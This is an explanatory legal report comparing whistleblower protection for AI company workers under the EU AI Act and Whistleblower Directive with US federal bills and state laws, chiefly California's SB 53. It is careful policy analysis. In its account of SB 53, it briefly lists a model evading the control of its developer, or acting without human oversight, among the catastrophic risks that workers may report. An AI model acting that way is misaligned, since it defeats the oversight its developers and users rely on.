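# Whistleblower protection under the EU AI Act compared with US federal and state law

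## The laws being compared and where each stands

Whistleblower protection laws bar employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger at work. The European Union and the United States both have such laws but apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) differently. The EU has a general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act). Since 2 August 2026, its general whistleblower law, Directive (EU) 2019/1937 (the Whistleblower Directive), has covered people who report breaches of that Act. The US Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI companies. Workers at US AI companies depend on general state statutes and on federal statutes written for other industries. Since January 2026, some in California have also been able to use a state law on the most capable AI models.

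### Why AI employees wanted protection

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company backed down because of press coverage rather than any legal claim.

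*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the promise would have covered even criticism based wholly on public facts. OpenAI apologised and said it would drop the terms from future contracts, but this did not change the law that had allowed them. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract violates an important public policy, and an employee who hopes a court will void an agreement still has to risk breaking it.

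In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The reach of a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking depends on what other laws make illegal, so the AI Act matters as much as the Directive in any comparison with Europe.

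Under these laws, retaliation means dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise harming a person because they made a report. A report that meets a law's conditions is a protected disclosure, and retaliation for it is illegal. Whether a dismissal counts as retaliation therefore depends on the reason for it, which can be disputed. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

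American workers start with less protection against dismissal than most European workers. In most EU countries, an employer needs a valid ground to dismiss someone. Employment in nearly every US state is "at will", meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that reason. A whistleblower statute is one such law. Where no statute applies, the worker must rely on judge-made law, under which courts typically forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help, a worker often cannot predict how a court will apply that rule.

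### The European Union, 2019 to 2026

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state from its start date. The other EU law is a directive, which sets a result that each member state must achieve by passing national law, a step called transposition.

The EU adopted the Whistleblower Directive in 2019 and gave member states until December 2021 to transpose it into national law. By July 2025 all of them had formally done so, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive, published on an AI Act website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The European Commission had not yet confirmed that the national laws comply. In a 2024 report, it had found that several of them needed improvement in the subjects they covered and in their measures against retaliation.

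The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers listed areas of EU law, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. The original list did not include AI. Article 87 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. On 24 November 2025, before that protection began, it opened a channel through which people with a professional connection to those providers can report suspected breaches directly, and anonymously if they wish. The Commission said that the Directive would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, and that confidentiality was the main safeguard until then, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen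 2026). A worker whose report also concerned, say, product safety or privacy might already have had protection under the older list.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed some of the Act's duties. The official evidence that it did not also postpone whistleblower protection is indirect. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published on 3 August, dates the start of enforcement to 2 August and lists the whistleblower tool among the means of enforcement. It announces no delay to whistleblower protection, but it also does not mention Article 87 or retaliation. The 2 August date for protection therefore rests on the Commission's clarification from before the amendment, and the August announcement is consistent with it.

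Employees in different member states also did not necessarily gain the same protection on that day. An employee generally cannot enforce a directive against a private employer and has to rely on the national law that implements it. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, noted that member states had not yet added the AI Act to those laws and expected that some might be late.

### American law in force

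No US statute corresponds to the Directive. By default, federal law gives a private-sector whistleblower no protection against retaliation. Congress has instead legislated subject by subject, in finance usually after a disaster:

- The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers only employees of the federal government.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of the energy company Enron and protects people who report fraud at listed companies.
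- The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the 2008 financial crisis, added a programme for people who report breaches of securities law.
- Separate statutes cover railway workers and the food industry, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees in general who file workplace-safety complaints.

These laws cover an AI researcher only if the complaint fits their subject. OpenAI employees tried to use securities law in 2024, when their lawyers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, arguing that the company's agreements broke securities rules. That argument concerned the contracts and gave no one a protected way to report a dangerous model.

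State law offers more protection. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects workers who report a violation of any law to the government or within the company. Before California passed its AI law, LawAI called this section the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models), because most of those companies have their headquarters in the state. Some other states' general whistleblower statutes cover certain warnings of danger even when the employer has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues describe this coverage as patchy, with New York the only exception, but LawAI's account of the Illinois Whistleblower Act shows that Illinois is another.

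Three states have also passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits do not apply until 2028. As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three laws that an employee can invoke.

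The Illinois act contains employee protections. METR describes bans on retaliation and on contracts that suppress disclosure, both mirroring California's, and an amendment to Illinois's general whistleblower statute. The evidence that New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers is weak. METR's overview equates the act's obligations with those in SB 53, including whistleblower protections, but its detailed account of employee protections covers only California and Illinois. Employees in New York may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

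### The bills in Congress

New federal law could preempt these state laws, leaving them without effect in the field Congress has taken over, or it could set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. A single bill can both protect whistleblowers and preempt state safety rules. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) objected to accepting preemption in exchange for whistleblower protection because, once the state rule is gone, the conduct a whistleblower reports no longer violates any law.

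Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) on 15 May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or serious dangers. The U.S. Congress record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R.3460, the same day. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the Senate committee's chairman in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill has not advanced since the day it was introduced, according to an unofficial tracker, congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Another unofficial tracker, LegisTrack's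 *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still lists the House version as in committee.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried a faster route by filing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version of the bill on 5 June and sent it to the full Senate (Ripon Advance, *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the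 Senate committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet acted. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so this entry could change at short notice.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, a text put out for comment before formal introduction. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), locates the whistleblower protections in Section 113. For three years, the title of the draft that contains this section would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. State laws of general applicability, such as California's section 1102.5, would survive, but SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts could be preempted.

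On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R.9925), drawn from the larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), covers transparency, audits, incident reporting and risk assessment under uniform national standards. That report does not mention whistleblowers, so the bill may omit the draft's Section 113. In August one cosponsor was pressing for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the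 summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Key date |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | In force through national laws | Transposition due December 2021 |
| AI Office reporting channel (EU) | Open | 24 November 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 87 (EU) | In application | 2 August 2026 |
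| General state whistleblower statutes (US) | In force; terms vary by state | Various |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | In force; federal employees only | 1989 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | In force; fraud at listed companies | 2002 |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Passed, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Passed, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
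| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | In committee in both chambers | Introduced 15 May 2025 |
| Amendment to the defence bill (US) | Not law as of mid-October; no later status established | Filed June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Released 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | In two House committees | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

Any of the federal bills that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats are set to take control of both chambers then, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Grassley's bill already has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican sponsors in the Senate. The Great American AI Act also has Democratic backers, including Trahan, but the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours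 of its release.

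## What can be reported, and who is protected

EU law protects people who report breaches of law. Some American laws also protect people who warn of a serious danger even if no one has broken a law, and some bills would do the same.

### Breaches of EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the EU rules in question. A company can therefore commit a breach even if it follows the letter of a rule. A worker can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, as well as an attempt to conceal one.

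The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe, when reporting, that the information is true and concerns a subject the Directive covers. Under the recitals, the paragraphs of reasoning that open an EU law, a worker who makes an honest mistake is still protected, and the worker's motives are irrelevant. A worker can report a reasonable suspicion without positive evidence, but unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public do not qualify.

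Article 87 extends the Directive to the AI Act and adds no test of its own (see the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 87*). Neither the Directive nor the AI Act protects a report just because it concerns a danger. A report about a risk to the public is protected only if some rule requires the company to prevent, assess or disclose that risk. Without the AI Act, an employee who thought a model could help people build weapons would have to suspect a breach of product safety law, or of the law in another area the Directive lists, to be protected. Member states may go further in their national laws, but the Directive does not require them to.

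The timing of the AI Act's duties also affects what employees can report. Many of the duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a company that ignores them does not breach the Act, so its employees have no breach of those duties to report. An employee could argue that a breach is already "very likely to occur" once the duties start, but the company could easily answer that it still has a year or more to comply. Older laws still apply in the meantime, so an employee can report a hiring tool that misuses personal data. The new dates do not affect the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

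The EU AI Act does not cover "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a worker could report risks that arise solely from internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model in its own operations. One could argue that a company has put a model into service if its staff rely on it every day, but the company could reply that it is still developing the model. California's SB 53 explicitly requires the largest developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and an employee can report a failure to do so.

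### Dangers that break no law

New York has the simplest American test. Section 740 of its Labor Law (New York State Legislature, *NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025) protects employees who report an activity, policy or practice of the employer that they reasonably believe either violates a law, rule or regulation or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects employees who object to the practice or refuse to take part in it.

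Until January 2022, a New York employee needed both grounds at once and, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, had to prove an actual violation. According to a ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System, the law changed partly out of concern for workers who report matters such as tax evasion, which do not endanger anyone's health. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that New York relies on this general statute, rather than on the RAISE Act, to protect AI workers who raise safety concerns. Lawmakers did not have AI in mind when they changed the statute. Illinois's general statute has a similar test, which requires only a good-faith belief.

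SB 53 has a much higher bar. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows one of two things:

- The developer has violated the act's own transparency rules.
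- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

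- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticises these limits in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths, a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, and a cyberattack of any size that a human directs. An employee would also struggle to estimate the harm from a new kind of risk precisely enough to know whether the law applies. In an earlier discussion of a draft of the bill, LawAI gave the example of a model that offers extremely effective guidance on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. The enacted list of weapons still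 leaves out conventional explosives.

The text of SB 53 protects employees who warn about a danger before anyone is hurt, contrary to a common criticism. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the act mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, because three of its four types of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. But that term helps determine which employees the act covers, and it doesn't limit protection to warnings given after harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that he thought the law applied "before or after" harm.

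At the federal level, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no casualty threshold. U.S. Congress documents show that the bill would protect a worker who reasonably believes that a report concerns any of the following:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

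Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the last item's reference to the company's response. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" without any such condition, and courts have interpreted that phrase for three decades. The bill does not define an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

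The first part of this argument is somewhat overstated, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the conduct qualifies. A worker would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the reasonable belief standard does not help an employee who discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day, because the company has not yet failed to respond. That first warning, the one most likely to prevent harm, might have no protection. Deleting the phrase would remove the problem, and Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in keeping it.

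The Great American AI Act is narrower. Its whistleblower section protects only people who report violations of federal law, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Bullock considers this protection nearly redundant because California law already protects such reports. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the omission in a later draft.

### Which people each law covers

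The Whistleblower Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. Besides employees, its list includes:

- self-employed people, and those who work under contractors, subcontractors or suppliers
- shareholders and board members
- volunteers and trainees, paid or unpaid
- former workers, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment

The protection also covers facilitators, who help someone make a report, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The European Union reasoned that these people are economically vulnerable if they speak up, whatever their contract says. For example, a supplier can lose business, and an applicant can be blacklisted.

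SB 53 protects far fewer people. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read this broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights. If a company notifies them by individual letter rather than by poster, its choice of recipients would at least show whom it considers covered.

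Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code still protects other employees in California. It protects them if they report that a company has violated SB 53, for instance by publishing a misleading safety statement, but not if they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. Neither law covers contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

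The legislature narrowed the range of people the bill protected late in the process. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and LawAI described the range of people in one draft as "close to ideal". The San Francisco Public Press found that the bill emerged from committee in a weaker form on 29 August 2025, and that by 5 September amendments had restricted it to employees in safety roles. The legislature did broaden the bill in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people in the draft that LawAI examined to more than 50 in the final act.

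Several early supporters objected to the narrowing. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, called it "concerning" and said the broadest definition always protects whistleblowers and the public best. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, complained that the final text covered "only certain people" and only certain threats. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had also recommended covering contractors and third parties.

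Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the three groups that the California Assembly lists as the bill's sponsors, gave the main defence of narrow eligibility. Gandhi said that AI companies had raised the risk to trade secrets and that wide eligibility would let more people use the protections unfairly. The sponsors wanted to balance these concerns against protecting whistleblowers. The trade-secret argument is weaker because the act protects reports only to public authorities and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press, so covering contractors would not have allowed them to publish trade secrets.

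Wiener did not defend the changes in detail and said he could not recall many of them. His communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. It is unclear who asked for which amendment.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a broader range of people than SB 53 but a narrower one than the Directive. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any role, but not shareholders, volunteers, applicants or helpers. New York's section 740 also covers contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock describes the Great American AI Act as protecting employees and does not say whether the draft would cover anyone else.

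### Outside evaluators

Many developers let outside organisations test their models before release. A researcher at one of these organisations might notice that the developer has reported only its favourable results, or has designed a test to understate what the model can do. But the researcher works for the evaluator, not the developer, and many whistleblower laws apply only between workers and their employers.

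The Directive protects external evaluators well. Reportable information includes breaches in another organisation with which a person is in contact through work, and the person is protected whether or not the work is paid. Protection also extends to the organisation a whistleblower works for, so a developer could not lawfully blacklist an evaluation organisation in retaliation. The main limit is geographical. Koivula and Koch explain that a person must be based in the EU or have an EU contract, which would exclude many evaluators in the United States.

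US coverage is much weaker. SB 53 gives evaluators no protection. New York's statute concerns practices "of the employer", which on a plain reading excludes a report about the employer's client. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a freelance tester whom the developer pays directly, but Gitau and colleagues conclude that an evaluation organisation's staff would have no claim against the developer. The bill appears to stop the evaluation organisation from punishing its own researcher, but the developer could still have the researcher removed from the project or end the organisation's access.

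Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a warning. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law were dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary rather than by the listed company. Grassley, who had helped write the provision, objected. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

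### Two reports under five tests

Two hypothetical reports show how these tests differ. Report A states that a general-purpose model lacks the cybersecurity that Article 55 of the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones. Report B warns of a danger that the company found in internal testing. It breaks no law but might injure 20 people or cost $200 million. Each whistleblower is an employee on the developer's safety team, works where the law in question applies and reports through a channel that the law recognises. The table treats both federal proposals as if Congress had passed them.

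| Law or bill | Report A: inadequate cybersecurity | Report B: a lawful danger |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Directive with Article 87 | Yes, if the AI Act applies to the model | No, unless the employee reasonably believed it was a breach |
| SB 53 with section 1102.5 | Only if the same facts break US law or create a catastrophic risk | No |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Only if the same facts break US law or endanger the public | Yes for the injuries, probably not for the cost alone |
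| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the lapse could expose advanced AI to theft | Only if the company seems to have responded inadequately |
| Great American AI Act | Only if the same facts break federal law | No |

Report A resembles an example that Koivula and Koch use to illustrate the Directive. But if the company has not released the model and uses it only internally, the AI Act might not apply, and there would then be no breach of Article 55.

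In California, a breach of Article 55 does not help the employee by itself. Section 1102.5 of the California Legislature's *2021 California Code* (2021) refers to violations of a "state or federal statute", and the AI Act is neither. However, SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An employee can report the company for not doing what its framework promised. Employees have less to report when a framework promises little, and Bullock describes xAI's as "barebones". The Great American AI Act could give a similar result at the federal level, since it copies some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word.

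The AI Whistleblower Protection Act fits Report A better than the other American texts do, because a security lapse qualifies even if it breaks no law. But the Act's definition of a security lapse covers only the risk that someone could acquire the technology. A weakness that let an intruder sabotage a model without copying it would be covered only if it qualified as a danger or a violation of federal law.

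Report B meets neither SB 53 threshold, since 20 injuries is not more than 50 and $200 million is well below $1 billion. In New York, the possible injuries could be enough if the danger is specific. The financial loss alone probably would not be, because the statute refers to public health and safety but not property. The federal bill has the same limit, except that it also covers national security.

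In the EU, the employee's best argument for protection with Report B is that they had reasonable grounds to think the danger involved a breach. The Directive protects them on that basis even if an investigation later finds no breach. An employee who knows that the company has complied with every rule cannot use this argument. If the company found the danger while testing an unreleased model, the exclusion for research and testing makes a breach of the AI Act even harder to argue.

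## Where reports go, and what happens if the employer retaliates

In the EU, the employee in Report A, who warns of inadequate cybersecurity, can report inside the company, to a national authority, to the AI Office or, under certain conditions, to the public.

### Reporting in the EU

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. The company must confirm receipt of a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow up, and give the employee feedback within three months of that confirmation. It must open the channel to its own workers but can choose whether to admit contractors and shareholders, so some people the Directive protects may have no internal channel.

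A worker may report directly to a national authority without first reporting inside the company, though member states must encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. The authority has seven days to confirm receipt and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If it has no power to deal with the breach, it must pass the report to an authority that does. Koivula and Koch list Germany's Federal Office of Justice and Ireland's Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner among the national recipients. Irish workers can also report to the regulator for a particular subject, but Ireland had not designated one for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote.

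The AI Office's whistleblower tool is the most direct route for Report A, which concerns a general-purpose model. According to Pingen, employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The employee submits a report in any official EU language, with documents if they have them, and does not have to give a name.
2. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days.
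3. Within fourteen working days, it tells the employee whether it is competent to handle the case.
4. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months or, in exceptional circumstances, six.

The European Commission says the employee can follow the case and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three staff members receive all the reports and that the Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. It gave the Office limited advice on the tool and said it could not verify the safeguards in practice. Its founder, Karl Koch, also co-wrote Koivula and Koch's guide and the critiques of the US federal bill by Gitau and colleagues and Sayidali and colleagues, so these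 works are not independent.

The Directive still protects an anonymous whistleblower whom the company identifies and punishes. To bring a claim, though, that person has to prove that they made the report, so they need to keep a record of it.

The AI Office invites a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. It welcomes information about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee could therefore also submit Report B, the warning about a lawful danger, but the Directive usually wouldn't protect them.

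People with no professional connection to a developer have fewer options. The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, and both require complainants to give their name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. One is only for businesses that build on another company's model. The other is open to the public, but the European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models, so the public cannot use it to report the problem in Report A.

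Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally", meaning to a national authority. This wording does not support a difference in protection against retaliation, although Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office opened its tool, expected reports to national authorities to receive the strongest protection. The employee still has to enforce that protection through national law.

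There may be a difference if the employee later wants to go public. The Directive protects a public disclosure in any of these situations:

- The worker first reported to an authority, with or without an internal report, and no appropriate action followed within the time limit.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
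- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy evidence.

The Directive defines external reporting as reporting to a "competent authority", which it defines as a national authority. So a company could argue that silence from the AI Office does not satisfy the first condition. The employee could reply that Article 6(4) treats the two kinds of report alike. Sending the report to a national authority as well would avoid the dispute.

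The European Commission's page on the tool gives no count of reports received. The Directive calls for annual statistics from member states only on reports to national authorities. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outsiders cannot tell whether any whistleblower's report prompted the requests.

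### The same report in the United States

Suppose the employee in Report A works in California and the company has also broken its own safety framework. SB 53 protects the employee for reporting this to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process and send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation. SB 53 is stricter here than the Directive, which leaves anonymous reporting to member states and requires feedback only once within three months. But SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond to the employee. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregate information about the reports each year, which should give California a public record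 that the EU tool does not yet have.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as drafted in the bill before the US Congress, would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it would protect reports to a supervisor or to someone the worker reasonably believes can investigate or address the misconduct. It would not create an AI reporting office, require companies to set up internal channels, or set a deadline for anyone to reply.

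An American employee can also use the AI Office's tool, as AIWI notes, but usually without EU protection against retaliation. SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. The federal bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without saying whether it must be American.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add this protection, under conditions much like the Directive's and with classified information excluded. They call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, but this is wrong for federal employees. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights. Private companies have a reasonable objection in cases like Report A, because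 publishing a security weakness could help someone exploit it. A rule could meet that objection by protecting only the disclosure of what the public needs to know. The Directive does this by requiring the whistleblower to have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

### Proving retaliation

Suppose the company dismisses the employee a month after the report. The table compares the employee's position under the three laws, treating the federal bill as if Congress had passed it.

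| | Whistleblower Directive | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee must prove | A report and a later detriment | That the report contributed to the dismissal | That the report contributed to the dismissal |
| What the employer must then prove | Duly justified grounds | That it would have dismissed the employee anyway | That it would have dismissed the employee anyway |
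| Main remedies | Full compensation under national law; interim relief | Legal fees and temporary court orders; no fixed measure of damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, other damages and legal fees |
| Clauses forcing disputes into arbitration | Void | No specific rule | Void |
| Reward for reporting | None required | None | None |

The Directive makes the first step easier for the employee, because the court presumes a link between the report and the dismissal. Under the American texts, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor", and much of the evidence may be in the company's internal messages. However, the American employer faces a harder second step, because it must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway. The Directive does not specify how strong the employer's proof must be.

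Gitau and colleagues suggest a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report. California already has this rule for reports under its general statute, section 1102.5. In this example, the rule would give the employee much the same starting position as the Directive does. A presumption matters most when neither side has strong evidence, which may be true of the disputed dismissal of OpenAI's safety executive.

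### What a dismissed employee could recover

Under the federal bill, the employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not delayed the case in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court before a jury.

The bill sets separate time limits for the first complaint and the lawsuit. It bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learned the key facts. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing a lawsuit until the later of the two dates, with an absolute limit of ten years. For the first complaint, the bill adopts the procedure of an aviation whistleblower statute, which allows only 90 days from the retaliation. An employee who relied on the longer limits could lose the claim before reaching court.

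Suppose the employee earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year. Double back pay would be $600,000 plus interest, on top of any compensation for other losses and legal costs. If the employee had earned $200,000 in another job during that year, a court would probably count only the remaining $100,000 as lost pay, and the doubled amount would be $200,000.

Many employees of AI companies also receive equity, and the bill does not specify whether that counts as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which median total pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. For an employee paid $300,000 in salary and $257,000 in equity, double back pay for one year would be $1,114,000 with equity included and $600,000 without it.

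Gitau and colleagues warn that a remedy might cover only 20 to 30 per cent of the real loss. In this one-year example, however, $600,000 exceeds the $557,000 in lost pay even if the court ignores equity. If the employee also lost three more years of equity at the same value, the loss would be about $1.33 million, and $600,000 would cover less than half of it. An employee could lose even more if the company took back equity they had already earned, as OpenAI's agreements once threatened to do.

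Courts might award some of this as ordinary damages, but the law is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues point to *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues note that employees of private companies often depend on company-run sales to turn shares into cash, so a company can pressure employees without cancelling their shares. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state that taking back equity is a form of retaliation, and Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay. Both changes would help, since the first would establish that the company broke the law and the second would determine how much it owed.

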